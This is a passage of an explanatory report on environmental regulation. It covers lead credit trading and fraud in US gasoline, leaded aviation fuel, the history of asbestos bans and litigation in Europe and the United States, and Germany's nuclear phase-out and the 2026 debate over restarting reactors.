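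Kerr and Newell (2003), in *Policy-Induced Technology Adoption*, used records from 1971 to 1995 to study when refineries installed isomerization units. They used a statistical model to estimate how a refinery's chance of installing one depended on its size, its existing equipment, the cost of the technology and the regulations in force. Stricter lead limits led to much more adoption. The gap in adoption between refineries with low costs and those with high costs was wider when refineries could trade credits than when each had to meet the limit alone. Economists would expect this, since a refinery with low costs could sell the credits it earned, and one with high costs could buy them instead of building an expensive unit.

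Trading achieved the same reduction in lead more cheaply than a uniform limit, which might have forced more refineries to install new equipment. It also gave some refiners a direct financial interest in strict limits, because their credits would be worthless without them.

### Cheating

Trading also made cheating easier. The limit was a ratio of lead to gasoline, so a company could earn credits by adding gallons as well as by removing lead. Large service stations began mixing alcohol into leaded fuel. A station that added 100,000 gallons of alcohol to a million gallons of gasoline containing 1.1 grams of lead per gallon earned 110,000 grams of credit. This was legal, and probably a cheap way to reduce lead. But the EPA had expected reports from about 250 refineries, and by the beginning of 1986 it was also receiving them from around 600 blenders, and many of those reports were full of mistakes.

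Some companies reported gasoline that they had never made, or invented savings from earlier quarters. Others left out imported fuel. A false credit could pass through several owners before anyone noticed, and by then the company that had created it might no longer exist. Most violations were small and came from small refiners, which made them harder to pursue than the few violations by large refiners that the agency had expected.

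The EPA started auditing suspicious refineries in 1985. By the end of 1986 it had issued 71 notices of violation and proposed $17.8 million in penalties, and in 1987 it issued 17 more notices, with proposed penalties of over $54 million. Some companies settled by giving up credits, about 150 million grams in total. That is 1.4% of what refiners had banked in 1985, but it counts only the violations settled this way. Newell and Rogers think that the programme's flexibility increased the number of violations, and that the programme would have been easier to police with fewer kinds of participant.

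The phase-out continued despite the cheating, partly because lead was easy to track. Refineries bought it from a handful of manufacturers, so the EPA could compare the amounts refineries reported using with the amounts manufacturers reported selling. Companies found it easier to lie about gallons of gasoline, and most enforcement cases involved those lies. The machinery exporters of the 1840s faced no similar bottleneck.

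### The rest of the world

Other countries followed at different speeds. Japan banned leaded gasoline for cars in 1986, according to Hackaday's *Why Leaded Fuel Is Still A Thing* (2026), and *Ethyl lead gas history* dates the European ban to 2000. Most poorer countries were still using leaded gasoline in 2002, when the United Nations Environment Programme began a campaign to end its sale.

By then, evidence of harm and workable substitutes had both existed for decades. EPA's *Implementer's Guide to Phasing Out Lead in Gasoline*, written for foreign governments, reports that many governments had already decided to remove lead but still did not know which alternative to choose, what it would cost, or how it would affect their refineries and older cars. American refiners had worked through these questions over many years and could spread the expense across their market. A country with one ageing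 refinery might have to replace equipment or import its fuel.

The sellers of lead had a reason to prolong this uncertainty, because their market shrank each time a country switched to unleaded gasoline. Innospec, formerly Octel, was the main remaining manufacturer of tetraethyl lead. In March 2010 it pleaded guilty in American and British courts. It admitted paying bribes to win business in Iraq, and its British subsidiary admitted conspiring to bribe Indonesian officials between 2002 and 2006 to keep buying the additive. The US Securities and Exchange Commission also accused it of paying Iraqi officials to ensure that a competing additive failed a field test. Innospec agreed to pay about $40 million in penalties, and in 2014 a London jury convicted two former executives, including a former chief executive.

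The bribery supports one part of the demand-pull theory. A company that still profited from leaded gasoline was willing to break the law to keep it on sale, and it concentrated its bribes on governments that had not finished phasing it out. But the company was trying to keep the last customers in a shrinking market. Indonesia stopped using leaded gasoline in 2006, and the countries that had already stopped did not go back. Algeria's filling stations sold the last leaded gasoline for cars in July 2021, 35 years after Japan's ban.

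### The aircraft that still use lead

Small aircraft with piston engines still burn leaded fuel, unlike jets, which burn kerosene. The usual grade is called 100LL, for "low lead", but Hackaday puts its lead content at 0.56 grams a litre, or about 2.1 grams a gallon. That is close to the American average for car fuel before the limits and 21 times the 1986 limit. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimates that about 175,000 of these small aircraft are flying in the United States and that they used 180 million gallons of 100LL in 2023. At 2.1 grams a gallon, they would emit nearly 400 tonnes of lead a year.

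As of November 2026, leaded aviation fuel is still legal in the United States. In 2024, Congress told the FAA to work towards eliminating it by the end of 2030, or 2032 in Alaska. Congress also barred airports that receive federal grants from restricting 100LL, the most common leaded aviation fuel, before those dates unless an acceptable replacement becomes available first. Without this rule, pilots might land at an airport that had no fuel their engines could safely use.

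In October 2023 the EPA formally concluded from the health evidence that lead from aircraft engines "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health and welfare". Limits on lead in car fuel followed once the EPA had defended a similar finding in court. The aviation finding requires the FAA to write a rule removing lead, but *EPA releases final avgas emission endangerment finding*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, told readers not to expect any immediate effect on supplies. In its *Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026), the FAA expects to start on that rule only in the second of four phases, after it has compared the possible replacements. Ryan (2026), in *Final Unleaded Avgas Transition Plan Is Here*, reports that the first phase should end in spring 2027 and that the national changeover has no firm schedule.

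Aviation lacks an unleaded substitute that works for all engines. An unleaded grade called UL94 suits most engines with modest power, but it doesn't resist knock well enough for high-performance ones. Walsh (2026) found in *San Diego Airport Tops U.S. in Leaded Avgas Sales* that pilots bought more than a million gallons of leaded fuel in two years at San Diego's Montgomery-Gibbs airport, even though it offers unleaded fuel.

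Three companies or partnerships have developed higher-octane unleaded fuels, and the FAA is testing them. Each developer says pilots can mix its fuel with 100LL, but none supports mixing it with a competitor's. If different regions chose different fuels, a pilot on a long flight could have trouble refuelling. Every aircraft will also need at least a new label, revised operating instructions and a logbook entry, and some may need engine changes. In Alaska, where remote villages depend on small planes for medicine and food, many airports have a single fuel tank that a barge fills once a year, so they cannot easily offer two fuels during a changeover.

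*FAA Releases Plan for Transition to Unleaded Avgas* (Thurber, 2026) reports that the FAA has indicated the dates may slip. Earthjustice, an environmental law organisation, complained that the draft plan ignored the real-world effects of any delay beyond 2030.

The supply of tetraethyl lead may run out before the law changes. The FAA says that the American market has only one supplier, which for years has been Innospec, and that this supplier has indicated it will eventually stop production. The agency names China as a possible alternative source and warns that an uncoordinated end to leaded fuel would disrupt flying, on top of all the costs of switching.

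## Why have asbestos bans held in many countries while the United States struggled to enact one?

Asbestos, like tetraethyl lead, was cheap and harmed people slowly. It is a group of six minerals that split into fine fibres, which resist fire and most solvents. Commercial mining of chrysotile, or white asbestos, began in Quebec in 1879. Within twenty years manufacturers had developed more than a hundred asbestos products, according to Gee and Greenberg's chapter *Asbestos* in the first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons*. Builders put asbestos in insulation, roofing sheets, floor tiles and cement pipes, and car makers put it in brake linings. Mines in South Africa and elsewhere also produced blue (crocidolite) and brown (amosite) asbestos.

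People who breathe in asbestos fibres can develop asbestosis (scarring of the lungs), lung cancer, or mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that usually kills within a year. Lung cancer tends to appear 20 to 25 years after the first exposure, and mesothelioma after about 40. A ban therefore prevents few deaths in its first decades, and a factory owner who has reduced dust must wait decades to find out whether the workers are safe.

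### From Lucy Deane to Irving Selikoff

Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust had injured workers' lungs. A year later Montague Murray, a London doctor, saw a 33-year-old man who had spent fourteen years in an asbestos factory. The man said he was the only one still alive of the ten people working in his room when he started. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but added that factories were reportedly taking more care over dust. Nobody checked the man's account of the nine deaths, and the inquiry did not recognise asbestos as a cause of industrial disease. By 1918 some American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

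Two British factory inspectors, Merewether and Price, published the first health study of asbestos workers in 1930. They found asbestosis in a quarter of the 363 people they examined. Nobody employed for less than four years had it, but 66% of those employed for twenty years or more did. The inspectors examined only current workers, so they missed anyone who had left because of illness. Their results led to the world's first regulations on asbestos dust in 1931. These covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and the authorities brought two prosecutions in the next 37 years.

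Doctors began to report lung cancer among asbestos workers in the 1930s. In 1953 Turner Brothers, which had a large factory in Rochdale, asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll to study deaths among its employees. He found that those with twenty or more years of exposure had ten times the expected risk of lung cancer. The directors tried to suppress the result, but Doll published it in 1955.

The evidence on mesothelioma came from South Africa, where a doctor noticed several cases of this very rare cancer near the asbestos mines. He and a pathologist, J. C. Wagner, traced the histories of 47 patients by talking to their families and colleagues. They found exposure to asbestos in all but two. Many of the patients had never worked with it, and some had played on waste dumps as children. Their 1960 paper suggested that a few months of exposure could be enough to cause the disease.

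Irving Selikoff, a New York doctor, had found asbestos disease in 15 of 17 patients from a single factory. The company refused to show him its records, so he used the records of a trade union whose members included insulation installers. Of 392 workers with at least twenty years' exposure, 339 (86%) had asbestosis. Their rate of lung cancer was seven times normal, and several had mesothelioma. Insulation workers were at greater risk than the people who made the material, although nearly all the earlier research and regulation had dealt with factories.

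In London, Molly Newhouse examined the hospital records of 76 people with mesothelioma. Over half had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did, and a third of the others had lived within half a mile of an asbestos factory. She and Selikoff both presented their findings at a conference in New York in October 1964. By then most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma, and producers could no longer plausibly deny that their product killed people.

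### The defence of controlled use

Producers argued that chrysotile was safe if its users controlled the dust, and that it was less dangerous than blue or brown asbestos. Scientists still disagree about how the three compare, but by 1986 the World Health Organization's cancer agency had concluded that all three cause cancer and that no level of exposure is known to be safe.

The other half of the defence was that modern factories had solved the problem. At the 1964 conference, researchers presented a study of Rochdale employees who had worked under the dust regulations, and suggested that the hazard might have been "completely eliminated". Few of those employees had worked in the cleaner conditions for the 20 to 25 years that lung cancer takes to appear, so the study could not have detected much of it. Gee and Greenberg point out that the same difficulty follows every improvement in a factory's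 controls, because its effect on cancer takes just as long to appear. In 1969 Britain adopted a limit of 2 fibres per millilitre of factory air, to be introduced gradually. Julian Peto, a cancer researcher, later told an official inquiry that one worker in ten would develop asbestosis at that level.

A factory can fit extractor fans, but a carpenter sawing an asbestos cement sheet usually has none, and neither does someone who demolishes the building fifty years later. Controlled use therefore requires a very large number of people to handle the product safely over its life, and many of them do not know that it contains asbestos.

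### How Europe banned it

British governments banned asbestos in stages, by type. In 1979 an official committee recommended a ban on blue asbestos, which the industry had already withdrawn, and lower dust limits for the other types. The government acted on the recommendations after a 1982 television documentary about Alice Jefferson, who had developed mesothelioma after a few months' work at an asbestos plant in Yorkshire. Britain banned blue and brown asbestos in 1985, and white asbestos (chrysotile) in November 1999.

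France moved more suddenly. Until the mid-1990s, an industry-funded committee that included civil servants and trade unions promoted the controlled use of asbestos. In July 1996 the national medical research institute, INSERM, attributed nearly 2,000 French deaths a year to asbestos, and almost at once the government announced a ban, which took effect on 1 January 1997. It allowed temporary exemptions for chrysotile only where no safer material could do the job, and officials had to review the exemptions every year.

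In July 1999 the European Union required all its members to ban chrysotile by January 2005. It let existing chlorine plants keep using asbestos diaphragms and let asbestos products already in place remain until the end of their service lives.

Most of the European asbestos market had gone by the time of these final bans. Gee and Greenberg report that imports stayed above 800,000 tonnes a year until 1980 but had fallen to 100,000 tonnes by 1993. Earlier restrictions and national bans explain part of the fall. The EU ban of 1999 had to overcome only the remaining demand, but it also prevented a return to asbestos.

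### Canada's case against the French ban

Canada exported nearly all the chrysotile it mined, and in 1998 it challenged the French ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO). In the case, known as *EC–Asbestos*, Canada relied on a rule that a country must not treat imported goods worse than "like" goods made at home. It argued that chrysotile was like the cellulose, glass and other fibres that French manufacturers used in its place, so France was discriminating against imported chrysotile. It also argued that France could have protected health by requiring controlled use instead of a ban.

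A WTO panel agreed in 2000 that the fibres were alike and that the ban therefore discriminated. But it allowed the ban under an exception for measures necessary to protect human life or health, and Canada appealed.

In March 2001 the Appellate Body, the WTO's highest tribunal, ruled more fully in France's favour. It held that the panel should have considered the risk of cancer when it compared the fibres, since carcinogenicity is a physical difference that buyers care about. It found that Canada had not shown that the products were alike once this difference was taken into account.

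The Appellate Body also found the ban necessary. Each country may choose its own level of health protection, and France had chosen to halt the spread of asbestos disease altogether. Controlled use was not a real alternative because it would have left some risk, especially for builders and people doing home repairs. France did not have to quantify the risk.

The French ban survived a government's determined attempt to overturn it. The WTO ruling also protected other countries' bans, because any member could now adopt the same aim and give the same reason for rejecting controlled use.

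### The American ban of 1989

The EPA tried to ban asbestos several years before France banned it. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the agency restrict a chemical already on the market if it posed an "unreasonable risk". The agency had to consider the economic consequences and choose the least burdensome restriction that would give adequate protection. The EPA picked asbestos as a test case because its dangers were well known.

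The EPA announced in 1979 that it intended to regulate asbestos, had a panel review more than a hundred studies, and issued a rule in 1989. The rule banned almost all asbestos products in three stages from August 1990, with the order based on how toxic each product was and how soon substitutes would be ready. The EPA expected the rule to save 202 lives, or 148 if future benefits were discounted, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million, which is between $2.2 million and $5.4 million a life.

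Manufacturers challenged the rule in the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which struck down most of it in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (Smith, 1991). The court accepted that asbestos was toxic but found that the EPA had not justified a ban.

One fault was procedural. For some products, the agency had based most of its case on exposure estimates borrowed from comparable products, but it did not announce this until after the public hearings, so manufacturers had no chance to dispute the estimates.

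A more damaging fault was that the EPA had compared a ban only with doing nothing. The court read the "least burdensome" requirement as ranking the agency's options by burden, with warning labels and similar measures near the bottom and a total ban at the top. To justify a ban, the agency had to calculate how many lives each lesser measure would save and at what cost, and show that none of them would reduce the risk enough.

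The court also objected to how the EPA used unmeasured benefits. It said these could tip a close case, but the agency could not use them as a "trump card" to justify any cost, however high. For some products, the ban would have cost a great deal for each life saved. Banning asbestos shingles, for example, would have cost $23.7 million and saved less than a third of one statistical life.

The EPA had won *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* in 1976 with several studies that were each inconclusive, because the judges asked only whether its conclusion about lead was rational. But the Toxic Substances Control Act required "substantial evidence", which Smith described as a more demanding standard. In *EC–Asbestos*, France could aim for no new exposure and reject controlled use because it would fall short of that goal. The EPA, however, had to weigh the remaining risk against the cost of removing it and prove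 that controlled use was inadequate.

One part of the ban survived, but it applied only where there was no demand left. The court said that the agency could ban products that manufacturers had once made but no longer did, and it clarified this soon afterwards in an order reprinted by the Environmental Law Reporter (1992). The remaining ban covered flooring felt, a few kinds of asbestos paper and board, and any new use.

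Drawing on EPA archives, Rothschild (2023) argues in *Unreasonable Risk* that the agency could have justified the asbestos ban on cost-benefit grounds with information it already had. Many officials and environmental groups had concluded that cost-benefit analysis made a ban impossible. Rothschild instead blames the agency's refusal to put numbers on many of the health benefits, and its long quarrel with the White House budget office over whether the EPA or the workplace safety regulator should handle asbestos. Quantifying the health benefits would have answered the court's complaint about unmeasured benefits, but the agency would still have needed to analyse every lesser restriction, so the law also deserves some of the blame.

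### What lawsuits did instead

After the 1991 ruling, American companies were free to go back to asbestos but continued to abandon it. American consumption peaked at 803,000 tonnes in 1973, according to *Asbestos*, the US Geological Survey's annual summary (Flanagan, 2026). Earlier Survey figures show that it had fallen to about 360,000 tonnes in 1980 and less than 50,000 in 1990, when the first stage of the EPA's ban had just begun. Consumption has been 500 tonnes or less every year since 2018, and in 2025 it was about 50 tonnes, all from stockpiles.

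Flanagan attributes the decline to health and liability problems, which led users to turn to other materials. The workers' compensation lawyer Jon Gelman traces the start of modern asbestos litigation to *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), which the Fifth Circuit also decided. Clarence Borel had installed insulation for more than thirty years and developed asbestosis and mesothelioma. The court upheld a jury's award against the manufacturers, holding that they had to know as much about their product's dangers as an expert would, and to warn the people who used it.

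Each manufacturer now owed compensation for products it had sold decades earlier. A company that kept selling asbestos added to the claims it would face decades later, and it could no longer say it had not known the risk. A product that was profitable to sell in 1980 could still lose money once its maker counted future lawsuits. The courts thus made companies pay for harm that the price of asbestos had not included.

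Johns Manville, the world's largest asbestos company, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 to deal with asbestos claims, although it was still profitable. Many other companies followed. The research organisation RAND counted about 730,000 claimants by the end of 2002 and estimated that the litigation had cost about $70 billion by then. A former Johns Manville manager later argued that medical research, insistent warnings and strict dust control might have saved lives, the company's shareholders and even the product.

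Lawsuits were probably not the only cause of the decline. The workplace safety regulator was also tightening its limits in the 1980s. European imports fell by nearly nine tenths between 1980 and 1993, about as steeply as American consumption, although European courts played a much smaller part. Litigation in the United States seems to have reduced asbestos use roughly as much as regulation did in Europe, but people could sue only after they had fallen ill. Some uses also continued despite the lawsuits, and by 2015 only the chlorine industry still bought raw asbestos in the United States.

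### The 2016 law and the 2024 rule

After its defeat, the EPA did not try to ban another existing chemical under the same power for 25 years. State governments regulated chemicals instead, and by the 2010s they had more than 1,100 laws on chemical hazards. Chemical companies disliked meeting a different standard in each state and began to ask for federal rules that would override state laws. According to Rothschild, this led to a bargain in Congress in 2016. Republicans got wider federal power to override state laws, and Democrats got a rule that the EPA cannot consider cost when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable. Congress also removed the "least burdensome" requirement, as Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA To Reconsider Asbestos Part 1 Risk Management Rule Following Legal Challenge* (2025) explains.

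The EPA used its new powers in March 2024, when *Asbestos Part 1; Chrysotile Asbestos; Regulation of Certain Conditions of Use* (2024) banned imports of raw chrysotile and set various deadlines for ending the remaining uses in chlorine plants, brakes and gaskets. Three companies were still making chlorine with asbestos at eight plants, which had about a third of the country's chlorine capacity. These plants pass an electric current through salt water, which produces chlorine at one end of a cell and sodium hydroxide at the other. An asbestos diaphragm keeps the two from reacting.

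These companies have a long time to convert. According to the law firm Goldberg Segalla, a company with several plants must convert the first within five years, the second within eight and the third within twelve, by 2036. A few gaskets used in handling nuclear waste can stay in use until the end of 2037.

The EPA valued preventing the cancers it could count at no more than $6,000 a year, while its highest estimate of the cost to chlorine makers was $43 million a year. It said it lacked the data to include many other benefits. Even so, a rule with those figures would have had little chance of surviving under the standard the Fifth Circuit applied in 1991. So the change in the law mattered a great deal, even though very little asbestos was left to ban.

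### The attempts to undo it

Trade associations and Olin, a chlorine producer, sued to overturn the parts of the rule that affected chemical plants. The United Steelworkers union and a group of public health organisations sued because they thought the rule was too weak. The cases were joined in the Fifth Circuit.

After the government changed, the EPA asked the court in June 2025 to pause the case while it reconsidered the ban, which would take about 30 months, according to Chemical Processing's *EPA Seeks Delay to Potentially Overturn Chrysotile Asbestos Ban* (2025). It planned to examine whether permanent workplace protection could remove the risk without a ban, the old argument for controlled use. Three weeks later the agency withdrew its request. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule* (2025) reported that the agency would consider issuing guidance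 instead of rewriting the rule. The government then defended the ban in court.

Industry's legal challenge also weakened in May 2026. In a filing, the American Chemistry Council (2026) and its allies stopped contesting the EPA's risk evaluation but continued to contest the ban. Olin withdrew from the case. Bloomberg Law's *Olin Drops Lawsuit Opposing EPA’s Chrysotile Asbestos Rule* reported that the company preferred to work with the EPA on its request for a two-year extension and was already developing other ways to make chlorine.

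Olin's departure mattered because the company could easily have shown that the rule applied to it. On 19 November 2026 the court dismissed every challenge because nobody had proved standing, meaning a concrete injury that a court could put right. Engelhardt (2026), writing for the court in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, explained that the trade associations had written almost nothing on standing and had not shown who their members were or how the rule hurt them.

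The other side also failed to show that it had standing to sue. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) reports that the Steelworkers described thousands of workers exposed to gaskets but did not name any of them. A firefighters' union cited data showing that firefighters have twice the usual rate of mesothelioma, but the judges described its claim of increased risk as conjecture. All the parties submitted more evidence after the hearing, but the court refused to consider it.

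The ban stands, and Gelman calls it the first asbestos ban under the 1976 Act to survive an appeal. But it survived because its opponents had prepared their case badly, and the court did not rule on whether it was lawful. Two months earlier, another panel of the same court, with one judge in common, had struck down a similar EPA rule on methylene chloride, a solvent, finding that the EPA had exceeded its powers and lacked sufficient evidence. National Law Review's *What's Next for the Future of TSCA* describes that decision as the first to interpret the core of the 2016 changes.

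That decision binds later panels of the Fifth Circuit (National Law Review, *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA’s Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing*). The EPA is already considering what it means for other chemicals. The court might well have struck down the asbestos rule if Olin had stayed in the case. A future administration could still amend the rule, and the first chlorine plants do not have to convert until 2029.

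### Where asbestos still sells

World consumption has fallen by more than half since 2000, from about 2 million tonnes to 930,000 in 2025. Most of what remains goes into cement pipes, roofing sheets and other building materials in Asia. In 1980 mines in 22 countries produced 4.8 million tonnes, according to IBAS's *History before It Happens*, from a group that campaigns for a worldwide ban. Four countries still have significant mines. Flanagan gives these estimates for 2025:

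| Country | Tonnes mined in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Russia | 310,000 |
| China | 250,000 |
| Kazakhstan | 250,000 |
| Brazil | 150,000 |

The Russian figure is doubtful. USGS (2025), the previous edition of the same survey, put Russia's 2024 output at 600,000 tonnes, but the new edition cuts this to about 307,000. IBAS's *A Peek behind Russia's Asbestos Curtain* (2026) quotes an assessment that newer data show production at "typical levels". If Russia still mines 600,000 tonnes a year, the world total is about 1.25 million, and much of the apparent recent fall did not happen.

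Brazil's asbestos ban has not stopped the trade. The Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that mining, selling and using asbestos were unconstitutional, and upheld that ruling in 2023, but the country's only producer is still exporting. In August 2024 the state of Goiás, where the mine is, gave the company five years to stop, starting only when the company and the state agree on a plan for closing the mine. They had not agreed by the end of September 2025.

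Governments have also failed to add chrysotile to the list of hazardous chemicals covered by the Rotterdam Convention, a trade treaty. The treaty requires exporting countries to share information about the dangers of listed chemicals and to respect each importing country's decision on whether to accept them. It does not ban the chemicals. The other five types of asbestos are listed, and the treaty's expert committee has recommended adding chrysotile.

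Adding chrysotile asbestos to the Rotterdam Convention's list of hazardous chemicals requires consensus, so a single government can block it. Canada and India were among those that objected when members first considered the listing in 2006. Canada dropped its opposition in 2012, after its last mines had stopped operating, and banned asbestos in 2018. Russia and Kazakhstan have since led the resistance, arguing that chrysotile is safe under controlled use, and members again failed to agree in 2025. A government can still ban chrysotile at home, as France did, but countries that mine it can keep it off the treaty's list as long as they object.

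## Why did Germany close its nuclear plants, and why have they not reopened?

The case for closing Germany's nuclear plants was mostly about what might happen. A severe accident was unlikely, but it could make part of a crowded country uninhabitable, and nobody had settled where to put the waste. German politicians had no evidence of harm comparable to the decades of asbestos deaths that doctors documented before governments banned the mineral, or to the lead that American regulators could point to in people's blood. As far as anyone knows, no accident at a German reactor has killed anyone living nearby. A 2007 study for the federal radiation protection office found that 37 children under five had developed leukaemia within five kilometres of a plant between 1980 and 2003, when the researchers would have expected 17. But on current knowledge the plants released far too little radiation to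 explain this, and the first phase-out law had passed five years before the study.

### From protest to law

Environmental and anti-nuclear movements began to form in the early 1970s, according to the Austrian parliament's *40 Jahre nach Tschernobyl*, and accidents in the United States in 1979 and at Chernobyl in 1986 drew more attention to them. In 1975, farmers, winegrowers and students occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in West Germany near the French border, and the utility eventually abandoned the project. The Social Democrats (SPD), who then led the government, supported nuclear power. Many who opposed this policy helped found the Greens in 1980, and the new party entered the Bundestag, the federal parliament, in 1983.

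After Chernobyl, radioactive rain fell on southern Germany, and parents kept their children out of sandpits. The SPD, in opposition and losing young voters to the Greens, resolved in August 1986 to end nuclear power within ten years. No utility started building another power reactor in Germany after the accident. The last three reactors, Isar 2, Emsland and Neckarwestheim 2, began operating in 1988 and 1989, and from then on the argument was about how long the existing plants should run.

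The SPD and the Greens won the 1998 election together. The Greens wanted the plants closed as soon as possible, while Chancellor Gerhard Schröder wanted an agreement with the operators, partly to avoid compensation lawsuits. The operators had no plans for new reactors and wanted to run the old ones without political interference. The two sides settled the terms in June 2000 and signed them on 11 June 2001, the date that Money.pl's *Niemcy popełniły błąd* (2026) gives for the deal. The resulting 2002 law banned new plants and let each existing one produce a fixed further amount of electricity, which gave it a total operating life of about 32 years. The Christian Democrats (CDU), their Bavarian sister party (CSU) and the liberal FDP voted against the law and promised to change it.

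### The extension of 2010 and its reversal

Angela Merkel of the CDU became chancellor in 2005, but she governed with the SPD, which protected the phase-out. After the 2009 election she governed with the FDP instead. In October 2010 the new coalition gave the older reactors eight more years and the newer ones fourteen. The operators had campaigned hard for the extensions and stood to earn billions from them, though the government took a share through a new tax on nuclear fuel.

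As the demand-pull theory predicts, Germany had therefore relaxed its 2002 restriction within eight years, when only two reactors had closed under it. Without the Fukushima accident, the newest German plants might well have run into the 2030s.

Most voters opposed the extension in surveys, however, and tens of thousands of people demonstrated against it in Berlin. The SPD and the Greens promised to repeal it as soon as they returned to power, so a company that spent money on a reactor because of the extra years risked losing that money if those parties won the next election.

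On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Three days later Merkel suspended the extension, and the authorities then shut the seven oldest German reactors for three months. Baden-Württemberg, which the CDU had governed since 1953, was to vote on 27 March, and its premier had been one of the loudest defenders of nuclear power. According to leaked minutes of a meeting with industrialists, the economics minister, Rainer Brüderle, attributed the shutdown to the coming elections. He said the minutes misreported him. The CDU lost power in the state, and the Greens led a German state government for the first time.

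In May 2011 the federal Reactor Safety Commission found that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against floods and power failures. An ethics commission appointed by Merkel accepted that the risk of German plants was the same as before the accident, but said people saw that risk differently because the accident had happened in a technically advanced country. It recommended an exit within ten years.

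The pro-nuclear group WePlanet argues in *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* that public fear, not technical need, drove the decision. That fairly describes the sudden closures in 2011, but the aim of closing the plants was much older than Fukushima. WePlanet also calls the eight reactors that closed that year fully operable, although two of them, Brunsbüttel and Krümmel, had hardly run since 2007 because of faults.

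The CDU/CSU, SPD, FDP and Greens voted for the new exit law, according to a question from the Greens printed in the federal government's *Genehmigungsverfahren zur Verlängerung der Zwischenlager für hoch radioaktive Abfälle* (2026). The Left, a socialist party, mostly voted against it because it wanted a faster exit. World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026) notes that nuclear power had supplied about a quarter of Germany's electricity before the accident. Eight reactors closed at once, and the other nine were given fixed closing dates, the last at the end of 2022.

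The 2011 law was much harder to reverse than the 2002 law because the parties that had extended the reactors' lives were now responsible for closing them, so operators had no large party left to ask for another extension. Other arrangements soon came to depend on the exit. The Greens' parliamentary group (Bündnis 90/Die Grünen) listed several in its statement to a parliamentary inquiry. The search for a permanent waste site is based on the assumption that the amount of waste will stop growing, as is the division of dismantling and storage costs between the state and the operators. The government also agreed to pay the operators €2.4 billion after years of lawsuits.

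### The gas crisis of 2022

Three more plants closed on schedule in December 2021. Two months later Russia invaded Ukraine, and over the following months it cut off most of the gas that German industry and heating relied on. The three reactors still running and the three that had just closed had produced 11.9% of Germany's electricity in 2021, according to KernD (2022), the nuclear industry's association.

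The SPD, the Greens and the FDP now governed together, with Green ministers running both the economy and the environment ministries. In March the two ministries advised against keeping the reactors open. Parliament had decided in 2011 to accept the risk of even the newest reactors only until the end of 2022. The ministries argued that parliament would have to weigh that risk again before allowing more time, and that the Constitutional Court might overturn its decision. They also thought that new fuel would arrive too late to help. They said the owners of the plants that had closed in December would need something close to a new licence under modern standards to restart them. KernD disagreed, arguing that the old operating licences remained valid until each owner received permission to dismantle its plant.

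Journalists later obtained some of the economy ministry's internal correspondence, and *Ennyi volt, végül csak elismerték*, in the Hungarian newspaper Világgazdaság, summarises what the magazine *Cicero* found in it. On 6 March 2022, ten days after the invasion of Ukraine began, an official wrote that the nuclear debate had to be over by Tuesday. In July one of the ministry's experts criticised its reasoning. A memo proposed looking into a limited extension, but according to *Cicero* it never got past the office of Patrick Graichen, the state secretary responsible for energy, to the minister, Robert Habeck. The fuel supplier Westinghouse said the ministry had never asked whether it could deliver sooner.

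These reports suggest that officials decided before examining the question properly. The reports don't show that new fuel could have arrived in time for that winter, when the gas shortage was most dangerous.

The CDU/CSU, now in opposition, and the FDP wanted to order new fuel and keep the plants running into 2024. Many Greens had entered politics to oppose nuclear power, and their party would agree only to keep two of the three plants in reserve until spring. On 9 October 2022 the FDP lost all its seats in the state parliament of Lower Saxony, which made it less willing to give way. Eight days later Chancellor Olaf Scholz of the SPD used his power to set government policy to order all three plants to run until 15 April 2023. His decision kept the third plant running, as the FDP wanted, but gave the Greens a final date and no new fuel, so the reactors had to run on the fuel they already had.

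The Bundestag approved this extension of three and a half months, and the plants closed when it ended. By then, 59% of Germans thought the closure was wrong and 34% thought it was right, according to a poll for the broadcaster ARD. Public opinion had turned since 2011, and electricity was expensive enough that the government had brought coal plants back into service. But the operators had spent a decade preparing to close the plants and did not campaign for longer operation as they had in 2010. The politicians who wanted a longer extension could get one only by breaking up the government during an energy crisis.

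### What the parties say in 2026

The CDU/CSU returned to government in May 2025, again with the SPD as its partner. Until shortly before, it had wanted to stop the dismantling of six plants, but it dropped the idea in the coalition agreement, according to a study by the bank LBBW (2025).

Friedrich Merz, the new chancellor, has criticised the exit more sharply than any of his predecessors. *Merzi sõnul oli tuumajaamade sulgemine suur viga*, from Estonia's public broadcaster ERR, reports a January 2026 speech in which he called the exit a serious strategic mistake that had left the country short of generating capacity. In April, according to Lenta.ru's *Мерц отказался верить в спасение Германии при помощи мирного атома* (2026), he said that the decision was not open to revision and that returning to nuclear power would not help. Lenta.ru took this from the Russian state agency TASS, so the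 wording is uncertain, but the position agrees with what his party has told parliament.

The far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD), the largest opposition party, has tried several times to get nuclear plants reopened. One of its motions asked the government to reopen five reactors, with about 7 gigawatts of capacity, so that it could subsidise fewer new gas plants. All four other parties voted against the motion in the economic committee in April 2026. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Wirtschaft und Energie* (2026) records the debate. The CDU/CSU members said that dismantling had gone so far that restarting was pure fantasy, and that no operator would do it. The Greens objected that nuclear electricity was expensive, and the Left said that nobody wanted to run the plants any more, or to insure them.

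They did the same in May, when the AfD asked for an end to dismantling and a return to nuclear power. According to the Bundestag's record of the debate, the CDU/CSU accused the AfD of playing down the dangers and reminded it of the damage at Fukushima. The SPD accepted that the war in Iran had changed the outlook for energy supplies, but said that restarted reactors would come too late to make a difference. The SPD also rejects nuclear fission on principle, and its parliamentary group has called fission the most expensive way to produce energy in a published statement.

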